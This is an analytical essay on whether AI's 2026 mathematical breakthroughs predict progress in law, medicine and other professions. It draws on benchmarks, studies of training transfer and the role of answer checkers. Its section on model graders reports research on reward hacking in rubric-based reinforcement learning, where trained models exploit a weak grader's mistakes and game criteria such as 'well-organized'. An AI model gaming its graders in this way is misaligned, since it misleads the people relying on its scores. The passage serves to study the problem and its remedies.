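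Mathematics suits this purpose, as it suits testing and training, because its results can be checked. If a computer has checked a proof, investors can accept that a famous problem is solved without understanding the proof, whereas a company that announced an excellent AI lawyer would have to argue about what "excellent" means. Chen made a similar comparison in March, saying that everyone would recognise a model's solution to Navier–Stokes as a big breakthrough, but that he wouldn't know how to verify a model's proposal for the next breakthrough in machine learning. OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes six months later and spent millions of dollars on computing for a $1 million prize, so the prize money can't have been its motive.

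Anthropic has said less than OpenAI about why it works on mathematics. In August it published *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), about a result that Claude found after an employee with no mathematical training told it to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. The post gives no reason for working on mathematics. It presents the result as the latest example of AI's rapid progress in the subject, and ends by suggesting that Claude, "like many of us", may underestimate the rate of AI progress. A company could publish that message to appeal to investors or because it sincerely wanted to warn the public.

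The results are real even if they also serve as a sales pitch. Grochow himself said that the models produce new mathematics and that nobody can dismiss it all as "BS". But if companies chose mathematics because outsiders regard it as the hardest thing there is, their choice is no evidence of which professions AI can enter next.

AI's success in one field has previously been a poor guide to its progress in others. Harris writes in *Knowledge Collapse* that AI researchers have pursued mathematics "as both a challenge and a trophy" since the 1950s. In 1958 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon predicted that computers would match people at mathematics, music, chess and psychotherapy within ten years. Chess took until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, and even then progress on the other three largely stalled until the 2010s. Musicians had little reason to worry about AI until about twenty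 years after Deep Blue's win.

### People who like mathematics

Many people at AI companies were mathematicians first, and they enjoy the subject. Bubeck spent almost 20 years in the field and said on the podcast that he loves it. Ryu used ChatGPT to settle a 42-year-old question about an optimisation method over three evenings, and a few months later took leave from UCLA to join OpenAI. Tenev started a doctorate in mathematics before he became an entrepreneur. In *Where have the International Math Olympiad Gold Medallists Ended up*, xquant traced the careers of former winners and found that OpenAI was among their top four employers, though it was by far the newest of the companies recruiting them.

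Enjoyment of mathematics could easily affect what a researcher tries first with a new model, though it is unlikely to explain spending millions of dollars on one proof. Former mathematicians can also judge the answers themselves. When Claude produced its result on the Riemann zeta function, two of Anthropic's own mathematicians validated it, and the company then asked two outside experts to examine the paper. A new interpretation of medieval tax records would probably have taken longer to assess. To the extent that mathematics came first because of who works at these companies, AI's success there is no guide to what it will do in other fields.

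### Coding

AI companies also put heavy effort into coding, where their motive is easier to see because customers pay for coding tools. OpenAI sells a programming agent called Codex, and Anthropic sells Claude Code. Neither company gives a revenue figure when it explains its mathematical work, but theorems alone are probably a small business. At OpenAI's prices, the tokens used for all ten of its August results would have cost a customer about $2,000, and there are far fewer research mathematicians than programmers to sell to.

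The two efforts also overlap. Claude found its result on the zeta function in two sessions of Claude Code, in which about 60 subagents ran 2,400 commands and wrote hundreds of Python scripts. Achim called it "an open secret in the industry" that training on a lot of code makes models better at reasoning. If he is right, some of AI's skill in mathematics may come from training on code. Sutherland would then have been about as justified in calling coding the proxy.

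In April, Ryu predicted that AI use in mathematical research would develop as it had in coding. He explained that mathematicians mostly used AI in a single chat, which held roughly as much text as a 50-page paper, too little for a deep result. The coding agent Codex could already work for much longer because it kept its work in files and periodically condensed its conversation. Within five months of his prediction, OpenAI's agents had worked for 88 hours on Navier–Stokes.

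For other professions, AI companies' interest in coding may be a more useful sign than their interest in mathematics. It shows that they will invest heavily in an occupation whose employers spend a lot on skilled labour. Law firms and hospitals also spend a lot on skilled labour, so AI companies would have a reason to pursue their work even if AI had made no progress in mathematics.

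## Whether skill at mathematics indicates skill at other intellectual work

When Sutherland called mathematics a proxy for other work that needs intelligence, he could have meant that the AI models that do well at mathematics also do well at law, medicine or programming (correlation), or that training a model on mathematics makes it better at those subjects too (transfer). Transfer matters more to a lawyer, because it would mean that companies working on mathematics are bringing an AI lawyer closer whether or not they care about law.

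Among people, skill at mathematics is a reasonable proxy for skill at other intellectual work because the two are correlated. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who score well on one kind of mental test tend to score well on others. But AI models learn very differently from people, so they need to be tested for the same pattern.

### Many tests on one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems for comparing models. Once the best models solve nearly all of the problems, their scores are too close to show which is better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, addresses this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on a single scale. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index drew on 41 benchmarks, and the group has added more since. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Google DeepMind funded.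 It borrows from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope determines how fast the score climbs around that point as capability increases. For example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, about 145, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. A model whose capability rises from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

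Epoch estimates all these numbers together from whatever scores exist, so a model doesn't need a score on every test. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, according to Epoch's newsletter of 11 November.

The formula gives each model a single capability score, however many subjects the tests cover. It therefore assumes that general ability exists, and the evidence for this assumption is that the formula fits the test scores well. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a model that is excellent in one field and poor in the rest may get a low capability score.

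Epoch AI also compared pairs of benchmarks to see whether they rank models in the same order. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

Much of this agreement may come from general progress over time, so it may support the proxy premise less than it appears to. A model from 2019 is worse than a model from 2025 at nearly everything, so almost any two tests will rank them in the same order. Epoch itself points this out. Comparing models released within a few months of each other would be more informative, though there would be fewer to compare.

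### What general ability leaves unexplained

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for other patterns in the same data. This technique finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the sum that accounts for the most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first of these sums, or components, accounted for about half of the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. Mathematics did not stand out. GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, had a weight of 0.30, against 0.25 for the easier tiers of FrontierMath, Epoch's own benchmark of hard mathematics, and 0.19 for its top tier. The top tier's weight may be low only because most models of the time could solve almost none of it.

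The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but weak at interpreting video and at advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it in Epoch's analysis were all Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics.

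The analyst described two worlds in which models would get much the same scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies every task, so a developer who improves it improves the model at all of them. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and models get better at all of them only because customers want them all and developers work on each. The analyst took Claude's profile as weak evidence for the contingent world.

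The canary argument is much stronger in a deep world, where an AI proof of a famous conjecture would be direct evidence that AI is getting better at law. In a contingent world, the proof would mostly be evidence that someone had paid for progress in mathematics, and AI wouldn't get better at law until someone paid for progress there too.

The analysis covers models up to about GPT-5, and Claude's weakness at advanced mathematics did not last. In 2026 Claude found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and then the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It may have improved because a general ability caught up, or just as easily because Anthropic, which now employs mathematicians such as Alpöge, worked deliberately on its mathematics.

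### FrontierMath and tests of other work

FrontierMath's top tier, Tier 4, contains problems that mathematicians wrote to be as hard as research. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

Scores on very long programming tasks were lower. Epoch AI built the MirrorCode benchmark with METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. Models have to rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long, and may work alone for weeks. The best model scored 56% (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 8 July 2026). *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 Code, before extra training, completed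 one of the 20 large software projects in SWE-Marathon. Experts would need up to 400 hours for each project.

Anyone who writes a benchmark decides how hard to make it, so these percentages don't show that AI is nearly twice as good at mathematics as at programming. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more generally that benchmark data can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. This makes lead time hard to estimate, because a score in law that is 20 points below the score in mathematics could mean a delay of three months or ten years.

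Employers in law and medicine may not want a general index. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indexes for fields including law, healthcare and finance. Each one weights abilities by how often they come up in the field's real tasks. A law firm choosing between two models with similar general scores would presumably compare their scores on the law index rather than in mathematics.

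A high score in mathematics may also mean something different for a model than for a person, as Daniel Litt explained in an interview with Epoch AI in January 2026. A person working on a hard problem usually doesn't know most of the relevant literature. They have to guess an intermediate result and then prove it or find it, which takes a lot of reasoning. A model that has practically memorised the literature already knows the result. Litt thought that a person who matched the models of the time on FrontierMath would probably be a very successful researcher, but the models were not successful researchers.

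Epoch rates each problem in its FrontierMath benchmark for the background knowledge it needs, the length of the work and the creativity involved. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did worse on problems that needed more background or more work, but its results did not vary with the creativity rating. Greg Burnham of Epoch said that GPT-5 and other models showed the same pattern. So at that time, scores on the benchmark did not reflect creativity, which most people would hope a mathematics test measures.

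### How scores can rise together without transfer

Suppose that a company releases four models in four years, and tests each of them on mathematics and law. These numbers are invented:

| Model | Mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 30 |
| Second | 40 | 45 |
| Third | 60 | 60 |
| Fourth | 80 | 75 |

The correlation is perfect, with every gain of 20 points in mathematics matched by a gain of 15 in law. But suppose the company got these results by buying more mathematics problems and more legal documents every year, and it now trains the fourth model further on mathematics alone. The mathematics score rises to 95. The pattern in the table predicts about 86 for law, but the law score stays at 75 because the model had no further training on legal documents.

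An outside observer can't tell from the first four models whether training on mathematics made them better at law. To find out, a researcher has to train a model on mathematics, hold everything else fixed, and test it on other subjects, as the company did with the fourth model.

### Training a model on mathematics alone

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 publicly available models that were good at mathematics and found that, for most of them, the gains had not carried over to other fields. To find out why, they trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same set of mathematics problems by different methods.

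One method was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, here from a larger model. The other was reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. The scores are percentages:

| Test | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
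| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| HEAD-QA (healthcare questions) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Imitation and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, worked about equally well for mathematics. But the model trained by imitation got worse at programming and much worse at following instructions, while the one trained by reinforcement learning improved on every test. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal representations less than imitation did. In mathematical reasoning, it mostly shifted logical words such as "but" and "so", whereas imitation shifted a wide range of words, many irrelevant to the problem.

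This is evidence for transfer, and AI companies do use reinforcement learning. But the model gained 43 points in competition mathematics, 11 in programming and less than 3 on the healthcare questions.

Later work makes the result look more fragile. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the same mathematics data to train the same Qwen model and a Google model, Gemma-3-12B. Both improved at mathematics, but their scores on other tasks often moved in opposite directions. On a test of using software tools, Qwen fell from 30.9% to 22.7% while Gemma rose from 43.3% to 52.6%. On a test of planning, Qwen rose by 12 points and Gemma fell by 4. The healthcare scores barely changed, with Qwen gaining 0.9 points and Gemma losing 0.5.

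The two studies also report different planning scores for the untrained Qwen model, 10.7% in Huan and colleagues and 54.3% in Cheng and colleagues, most likely because they ran the test differently. An untrained model can often produce the right answer but not in the format the marking program expects, so any training that teaches it the format will look like a gain in reasoning. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports that one model scored only 13% on a mathematics test largely because it did not follow the answer template. The most striking gain that Huan and colleagues found outside mathematics, from 10.7% to 65.4% in planning, is therefore probably due in large part to a change in format.

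Cheng and colleagues think transfer is so erratic because reinforcement learning mainly changes which strategy a model picks. They sorted Qwen's answers by strategy and found that the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. But training did more than narrow the choice, since about 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original model.

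In their idealised mathematical model, training on mathematics removes the strategies that mathematics doesn't reward and keeps the relative popularity of the rest. On a task from another field, the chance of picking a strategy that works is then:

P(works, after training) = P(favoured and works, before) / P(favoured, before)

Training a model on mathematics can help or hurt its work in another field, depending on whether that field needs the habits that mathematics rewards. Suppose that a model facing a legal question chooses strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time, and that only B works. If training on mathematics makes the model drop C, its chance of success rises from 30% to 0.30/0.80, or about 38%. If the training makes it drop B instead, the chance falls to zero.

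### Whether other subjects transfer better

In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on six subjects and found that mathematics was among those that transferred least to other tasks. Training on questions about tables raised scores on simulation tasks by 14.6 points, while the same amount of training on mathematics raised them by 5.0. This is evidence against mathematics being a uniquely good proxy for intelligence, since one might expect practice at such a proxy to help more than practice at other things. Yang and colleagues suspect that models have already been trained on so much mathematics that more of it only sharpens a skill they have. When they gave a model less mathematics and more of the subjects that transferred well, it still improved at mathematics.

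*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey, however, reports strong transfer for mathematics, code and science, and attributes it to how much of them models see in early training. Yang and colleagues use the same fact to explain weak transfer. Both could be right if practice at other subjects easily improves a model's performance in a subject it has already seen a lot of, but practice at that subject does little to improve its performance in others.

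An experiment by Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, fits that reading. They trained one copy of a small Qwen model on 5,000 mathematics problems, with a program checking the answers, and another on 5,000 ordinary chat requests, with a second AI model scoring each reply by how much people would like it. On a standard mathematics test, the original model scored 71.6%, and the mathematics-trained copy scored 79.8%. The chat-trained copy scored 79.2%, even though its training used no reference answers. The two copies also scored within a point of each other on one programming test. Training on mathematics improved conversation too, but much less than training on chat did. On a benchmark that compares a model's replies with those of another model, the original model won 4.3% of the time, the mathematics-trained copy 29.9% and the chat-trained copy 61.2%.

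If almost any training improves a model's mathematics, then mathematics is a sensitive measure, as a canary should be. But a lawyer cannot tell from a higher score in mathematics which ability has improved, or whether legal work needs that ability.

Other studies suggest that ways of working carry over best. Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 programming tasks that the company had built. The model improved on all six outside programming benchmarks they tried, and went from one completed project to five on SWE-Marathon. The original model had often failed by a small margin because it dropped a requirement or tested only the cases its program already handled. Mehta and colleagues concluded that the model had learned "a way of finishing work" rather than new knowledge. They also cite their group's earlier work, in which training on office tasks that involved no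 programming raised a programming benchmark score from 20.5% to 26.3%. Lawyers and accountants also need to check their work against the full list of requirements.

Mathematics problems may be a poor way to learn some of these habits. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that agents did better in unfamiliar environments if their training had involved complex planning and a lot of information at each step, and that adding small amounts of irrelevant detail made them more robust. Mathematics can require planning, but a well-posed problem contains almost nothing irrelevant, whereas a client's account of a dispute may be mostly irrelevant.

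All the experiments that trained models on mathematics used models with at most 14 billion parameters and fairly short training runs. Transfer might be stronger in the much more powerful systems that solved the famous problems, or it might be weaker if those systems have already learned most of what they can from mathematics.

### When the measure becomes the target

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure loses its value once people make it their target. A school that wants better exam results can teach its pupils more or drill them on past papers. If it drills them, the results go up, but parents can learn less from them about what the pupils know.

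AI companies targeted mathematics partly because it looked like a good measure of reasoning. The more they train models on it directly, the weaker a model's score becomes as evidence of its other abilities. The score can even become a worse guide to mathematical ability. After Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen, its success rate on AIME 2024 with one attempt per problem rose from about 16% to 33%. But with 1,024 attempts per problem, the original model solved 90% of the problems at least once, while the trained model solved only 83%. The training made success more reliable but slightly narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. On the 2025 exam, however, the range grew.

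Open problems are harder to game than exams. Nobody could have trained a model on the solution to the unit distance problem, because there wasn't one, so the result is good evidence of mathematical ability. It doesn't show whether that ability extends to other subjects. On that question, OpenAI's Bubeck told Johnson (2026), in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, that the model was a general one, not tuned for mathematics.

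If a company had built a machine that could only do geometry, its success would mean very little for lawyers. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, could only play Go. Bubeck's reply rules out such a narrow system for the unit distance result, which makes the proxy premise more plausible. But a general model may still have been trained heavily on mathematics. To show transfer between mathematics and other work, OpenAI would have to train the same model without the mathematics, or without everything else, and compare the results. That would be expensive, and OpenAI has no commercial reason to do it.

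Bubeck himself told Johnson that these models don't understand why they are doing something and have no broader agenda that a given problem fits into.

### Uneven ability and Litt's forecasts

Researchers often call AI's abilities "jagged", meaning that a model can be superhuman at one task and poor at another that seems no harder to a person. In January, Litt saw this within mathematics too. He thought models were better than he was at proving certain inequalities, but "just not that good" at algebraic geometry and number theory. Developments over the following months cast doubt on that assessment. The unit distance result used algebraic number theory, the Jacobian conjecture belongs to algebraic geometry, and the Riemann hypothesis is the most famous problem in number theory. Experts who find a model hopeless at some part of their job this year should probably not count on that lasting.

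Litt also predicted that AI would not solve any of the Millennium Prize Problems on its own in the next ten years, but OpenAI's agents solved one in eight months. Litt had been more open-minded about ordinary research, giving a 25% chance that by early 2030 AI would regularly produce papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, the field's top journal, for about $100,000 each.

In the interview, Litt explained his caution by saying that AI could not learn new techniques, be creative when necessary, or stay with one task for six months. He said these problems held AI back in any economically valuable work, and he thought it very unlikely that mathematics required something extra that other jobs did not. He expected that AI would more or less have to overcome these problems to become very good at mathematics. If that were right, the successes of 2026 would be excellent evidence for the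 proxy premise, because AI could not have had them without also becoming able to do most other work.

It does not seem to have happened quite like that. OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes in less than four days, and most of the October results took far less work than that. No system had to work on a problem for six months. AI got around this obstacle in mathematics, but the obstacle may still protect a lawyer whose case unfolds over half a year. Litt had allowed for this, saying that if he was wrong about the ingredients, mathematics might advance before other areas did. But the MirrorCode results show that models had also become able to do useful programming over much longer periods, so mathematics was not advancing alone.

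Litt named some signs that would change his mind about AI as a researcher: an interesting new definition, a good question, a new technique or the beginnings of a theory. According to Noam Brown, OpenAI's model was still not building theories in August. Deciding which questions are worth asking is also a large part of a historian's or senior lawyer's work. If theory-building is the part of mathematics most like other expert work, AI's successes up to August had come mainly from the parts least like that work.

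## Why it matters that mathematical answers can be checked

When AI solved famous mathematical problems, a computer or a handful of specialists could settle whether each proof was correct. Few other experts do work that can be checked this way. The most serious objection to the carry-over premise is therefore that mathematics may be the easiest expert work for AI, however hard people find it. If so, AI's success there should barely change a lawyer's estimate of when AI will master law.

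### What mathematics has in its favour

A program can check a proof regardless of who wrote it or how strange it looks. Such a check settled the Riemann hypothesis before anyone could have read the proof.

Mathematicians also state their problems completely. A conjecture and the definitions behind it usually fit on a page or two, and a model needs little else except the published literature. A lawyer's client, however, may leave out a decisive fact, so the lawyer has to know what to ask.

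Pure mathematics needs no laboratory or confidential records, so an AI needs only computing power to attempt a proof. OpenAI could put thousands of agents to work on Navier–Stokes at once. By contrast, a biologist may have to wait weeks for cells to grow, much of a doctor's evidence is in files that a hospital can't publish, and a barrister can't run the same trial thousands of times.

Finally, failures in mathematics don't reduce the value of a success. In October, OpenAI's model made little progress on about ten of every eleven problems it tried, but it still produced hundreds of results. That failure rate would be unacceptable in a surgeon. Terence Tao made the same point to Patel in *Terence Tao*, an interview from early 2026. By then, AI had helped to solve about 50 of the roughly 1,100 problems on a list of Paul Erdős's questions. But systematic studies had found a success rate of only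 1% or 2% on any given problem, and people heard mostly about the successes.

### How a checker helps during training and afterwards

In reinforcement learning, the checker supplies the score. If all of a model's attempts at a problem get the same score, the model learns nothing from that problem, so developers need problems that the model solves only some of the time. They also need scores for far more attempts than any staff of experts could read. Those scores must be accurate, because training reinforces any answer that scores well, even a wrong one.

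Mathematical answers can be checked without Lean. For a contest problem, a list of correct answers is enough. When Patel and Grant Sanderson spoke on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June, Patel doubted that Lean had contributed much to AI's recent progress, since the reasoning that OpenAI published for the unit distance problem contained no Lean. Sanderson partly agreed. Google DeepMind's Olympiad system worked in Lean one year and in ordinary language the next.

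Once a model has been trained, a checker can pick out the right answer from many attempts. If the model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, the chance that 300 attempts all fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%. With a perfect checker, the model therefore finds a solution within 300 attempts about 95% of the time.

Now suppose the checker passes every right answer but also passes 5% of the wrong ones. Of the 300 attempts, about 3 are right and 297 are wrong, and about 15 of the wrong ones get through. Only 3 of the 18 accepted answers, or about 17%, are right. In general:

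share of accepted answers that are right = s / (s + (1 − s) × e)

Here s is the model's success rate and e is the share of wrong answers that the checker passes. The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula, so more computing produces more accepted answers but doesn't raise the share of them that are correct. A second check would raise that share to about 80% if its mistakes were independent of the first check's, but a convincing wrong argument tends to pass both.

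Harder problems need a better checker. If only one attempt in 10,000 is right, a checker that accepts 5% of wrong answers leaves one right answer among about 500 accepted ones. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that when 10,000 answers were sampled for each of a set of school and competition problems, the right answer to many of them turned up only occasionally. Choosing the most common answer doesn't work for those problems. The same paper places software between mathematics and ordinary writing in how well answers can be checked, because tests can check a program automatically but are less thorough than a proof checker and may pass faulty code.

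A wrong answer that gets through also does some harm. With the 5% checker, about five wrong answers get through for every right one, so the process is worthwhile only if a right answer does at least five times as much good as a wrong one does harm. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) modelled this trade-off for programming tasks. When a wrong answer did ten times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts for almost every model was zero.

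In mathematics, errors mostly waste readers' time, but the wasted time adds up. Sanderson cited the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who worries about AI producing ten papers a day. Even if 99 out of 100 are correct, readers can't tell whether a given paper deserves weeks of study. A Lean certificate removes that doubt, and Sanderson said that "every other field would kill for that".

Astronomy has an old example of an imperfect check. Johannes Kepler found his third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun to the length of its year, by fitting a curve to six planets. Johann Bode later used the same six distances to fit a rule for the planets' spacing. His rule passed two new tests when Uranus and the asteroid Ceres were found where it predicted. Neptune did not fit, and Tao described the rule to Patel as a numerical fluke. For decades astronomers could not tell that Kepler's curve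 was a law of nature and Bode's was a coincidence.

### Wei's law and its limits

The AI researcher Jason Wei turned the importance of checking into a prediction in 2025. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposed that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how checkable the task is. The ideal task has five properties:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
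2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The check tracks quality closely.
5. The check can rank solutions, and not just pass or fail them.

One of his examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of equal size. He expected AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years. A new diet of bison and broccoli is at the other extreme, since it takes seconds to propose and years to test.

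Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks that researchers have proposed, and that nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to check. This shows that AI does well at checkable tasks. It is weaker evidence that AI does badly at other tasks because, as Wei points out, few popular benchmarks exist for them. The 2026 results in mathematics fit his prediction, but they don't test whether AI does badly at tasks that are hard to check.

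Karpathy made a similar argument about jobs in *Verifiability*. In the 1980s, the best predictor of whether computers would take over a job was whether someone could write down the rules for doing it. Now, he argued, the best predictor is whether an AI can practise the job, which means it can start again from the same point, make many attempts, and get an automatic score for each. At other tasks, he wrote, AI must improve by imitation or, "fingers crossed", by generalising from what it has practised.

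Patel thinks people overrate the score and neglect the other two requirements. Anyone can see whether an AI has booked an event on a website, yet AI had been slow to learn to use a computer. Patel attributed this to shopping sites blocking automated visitors, which stops a developer from running a thousand copies of the same purchase. Starting a business is even harder to repeat, because the market has changed by the second attempt and nobody can be sure which decision made the difference.

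AI models have since become better at using computers. In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The previous model scored 65.7% and took almost twice as long. Patel's obstacle was therefore partly an engineering problem, which a company can reduce by paying for copies of websites. Economic forecasting doesn't allow the same approach, because nobody can build a copy of next year's economy.

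How easily an answer can be checked also depends on how much work people do beforehand. Wei's example is a programming exercise, which is tedious to mark by reading the code but quick to mark once someone has written good tests. But writing the tests takes judgement, and Keles, a programmer whose essay Wei recommends, doubts that two people would write the same tests for the same system. The equivalent in law would be deciding what a good contract has to achieve.

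### Advances that take a century to judge

Even in mathematics, a checker can't assess everything. Patel suggested to Sanderson that it can take a hundred years to find out whether a new concept was worth inventing, and Sanderson supported this with history.

Mathematicians had long had formulas like the quadratic formula taught in school for equations of the third and fourth degree, and they wanted one for the fifth. Around 1770, Joseph-Louis Lagrange noticed that the existing formulas depended on symmetry, meaning what happens to certain expressions when you swap the solutions. This didn't give him a formula for the fifth degree or a proof that there isn't one. Niels Henrik Abel later proved that no general formula exists. Évariste Galois then took the idea of symmetry much further, but reviewers rejected his papers, which were incomplete and hard to follow. He died after a duel in 1832.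 Joseph Liouville published Galois's work 14 years later, and Camille Jordan wrote the first full treatment in 1870. The resulting subject, group theory, helped physicists predict quarks in the twentieth century.

Lagrange would have earned nothing from a reward for solving open problems, and a reward based on the reviewers' opinions would have trained a model to avoid Galois's idea. Sanderson wondered whether developers could reward brevity instead, since a good theory explains a lot with few concepts, but he didn't think this would be easy.

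Tao told Patel that a model may never be able to learn by reinforcement to judge whether an idea will be fruitful, because that depends partly on what other people later do with the idea. A correct idea can even look worse than a wrong one at first. Copernicus put the sun at the centre of the planets, but his predictions were less accurate than those of Ptolemy's earth-centred system, which astronomers had been correcting for centuries.

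A historian would therefore learn more from the signs of theory-building that Litt is looking for, such as an interesting new definition, than from another famous proof. Those signs would show that AI had become good at something that has no automatic reward.

### Models as graders

Developers training a model on medicine or law can replace the checker with a second model that grades the answers. The grader often uses a rubric, a written list of marking criteria for the question.

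In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues had models use reference answers to write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical questions. In the simplest version, an answer's reward is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria. With only one criterion, this is the same as marking a sum right or wrong. Suppose a question about chest pain has four criteria: the answer must send the patient to hospital (essential, weight 1.0), should ask about medication (important, 0.7), can explain the likely tests (optional, 0.3) and must avoid false reassurance (0.9). An answer that does everything except ask about medication scores 2.2/2.9, or 0.76.

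Training with rubrics raised a small model's score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that is itself graded against criteria written by doctors. The small model scored 23.9% after training with a grader that gave each answer a single mark without criteria. It scored 32.0% when the grader used a rubric that a model had written without a reference answer, and 35.9% when the rubric was based on one. Rubrics written by doctors produced 34.8%. Expert knowledge therefore helped, but a model could turn it into criteria about as well as doctors could.

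The grader was GPT-4o-mini, a fairly weak model that also marked the main results. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained a similar model with the same grader and had three much stronger models mark the answers again. Early in the medical training, the stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria for which the grader had newly given credit. By the end, they rejected 65%. Typically, a criterion had two requirements and the grader gave credit when the answer met only one.

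This is worse than the 5% checker, whose error rate stays the same. Training reinforces whatever scores well, including answers that exploit the grader's mistakes, so the errors become more common. With a stronger grader, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend.

But a stronger grader can't fix a bad rubric. When the three judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the medical questions. When they compared the same answers without it, they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should include, because listing those is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead. The judges were models too, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each version only once, but the pattern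 appeared in all four of their main experiments.

Developers have partial remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes how a model can learn to open every answer with a bulleted summary, which meets the criterion "well-organized" whatever the content. It proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria each time so that such tricks raise the model's score less reliably. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites work in which combining rubrics for open-ended questions with automatic checks for the rest worked better than using either alone. AI graders have also helped in mathematics. Patel described how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained one model to judge proofs in ordinary language and another to evaluate the first model's judgments.

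Graders may be least useful at the top of a profession. Sanderson thinks models can tell a B essay from an A essay, but not an A essay from one that people would choose to read. A model trained on such grades could learn to do a junior lawyer's work competently without getting any closer to the skill of a partner whom clients ask for by name.

### Simulated workplaces

Companies have also started to build simulated workplaces where an AI can practise office work. The benchmark *APEX-Agents* (2026) contains 33 of them, with their own files and software, and 480 tasks written by investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers.

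A simulation gives a model the fresh starts that Patel found missing. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) simulated a computer-parts shop with more than 2,500 customers, orders, products and other records. The model they trained attempted each task 16 times, each time in its own copy of the shop, and a second model graded the results against experts' criteria. After one pass through 1,000 tasks, the trained model completed 36.8% of a separate set of tasks, up from 25.4%. It also improved by 4.5 to 7.4 percentage points on three outside tests, so some of what it learned was useful beyond the simulated shop.

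These workplaces need to be realistic. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a model that completed 12.8% of office tasks after practising with one service at a time, and 33.3% when it practised instead with several connected services, using the same number of examples.

Experts are expensive, so Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) automated the construction of tasks in *WorkGenesis*. Their system finds real files on the web, creates a task around them and has an AI agent try it. If the agent fails because the task or its marking criteria make no sense, the system repairs them, and it drops the task after three unsuccessful repairs. Training on 20,000 of these tasks raised a small model's score on the APEX-Agents tasks from 13.4% to 25.2%. However, the small model learned by imitating a stronger one, which is a good way to catch up but less promising for surpassing every existing expert.

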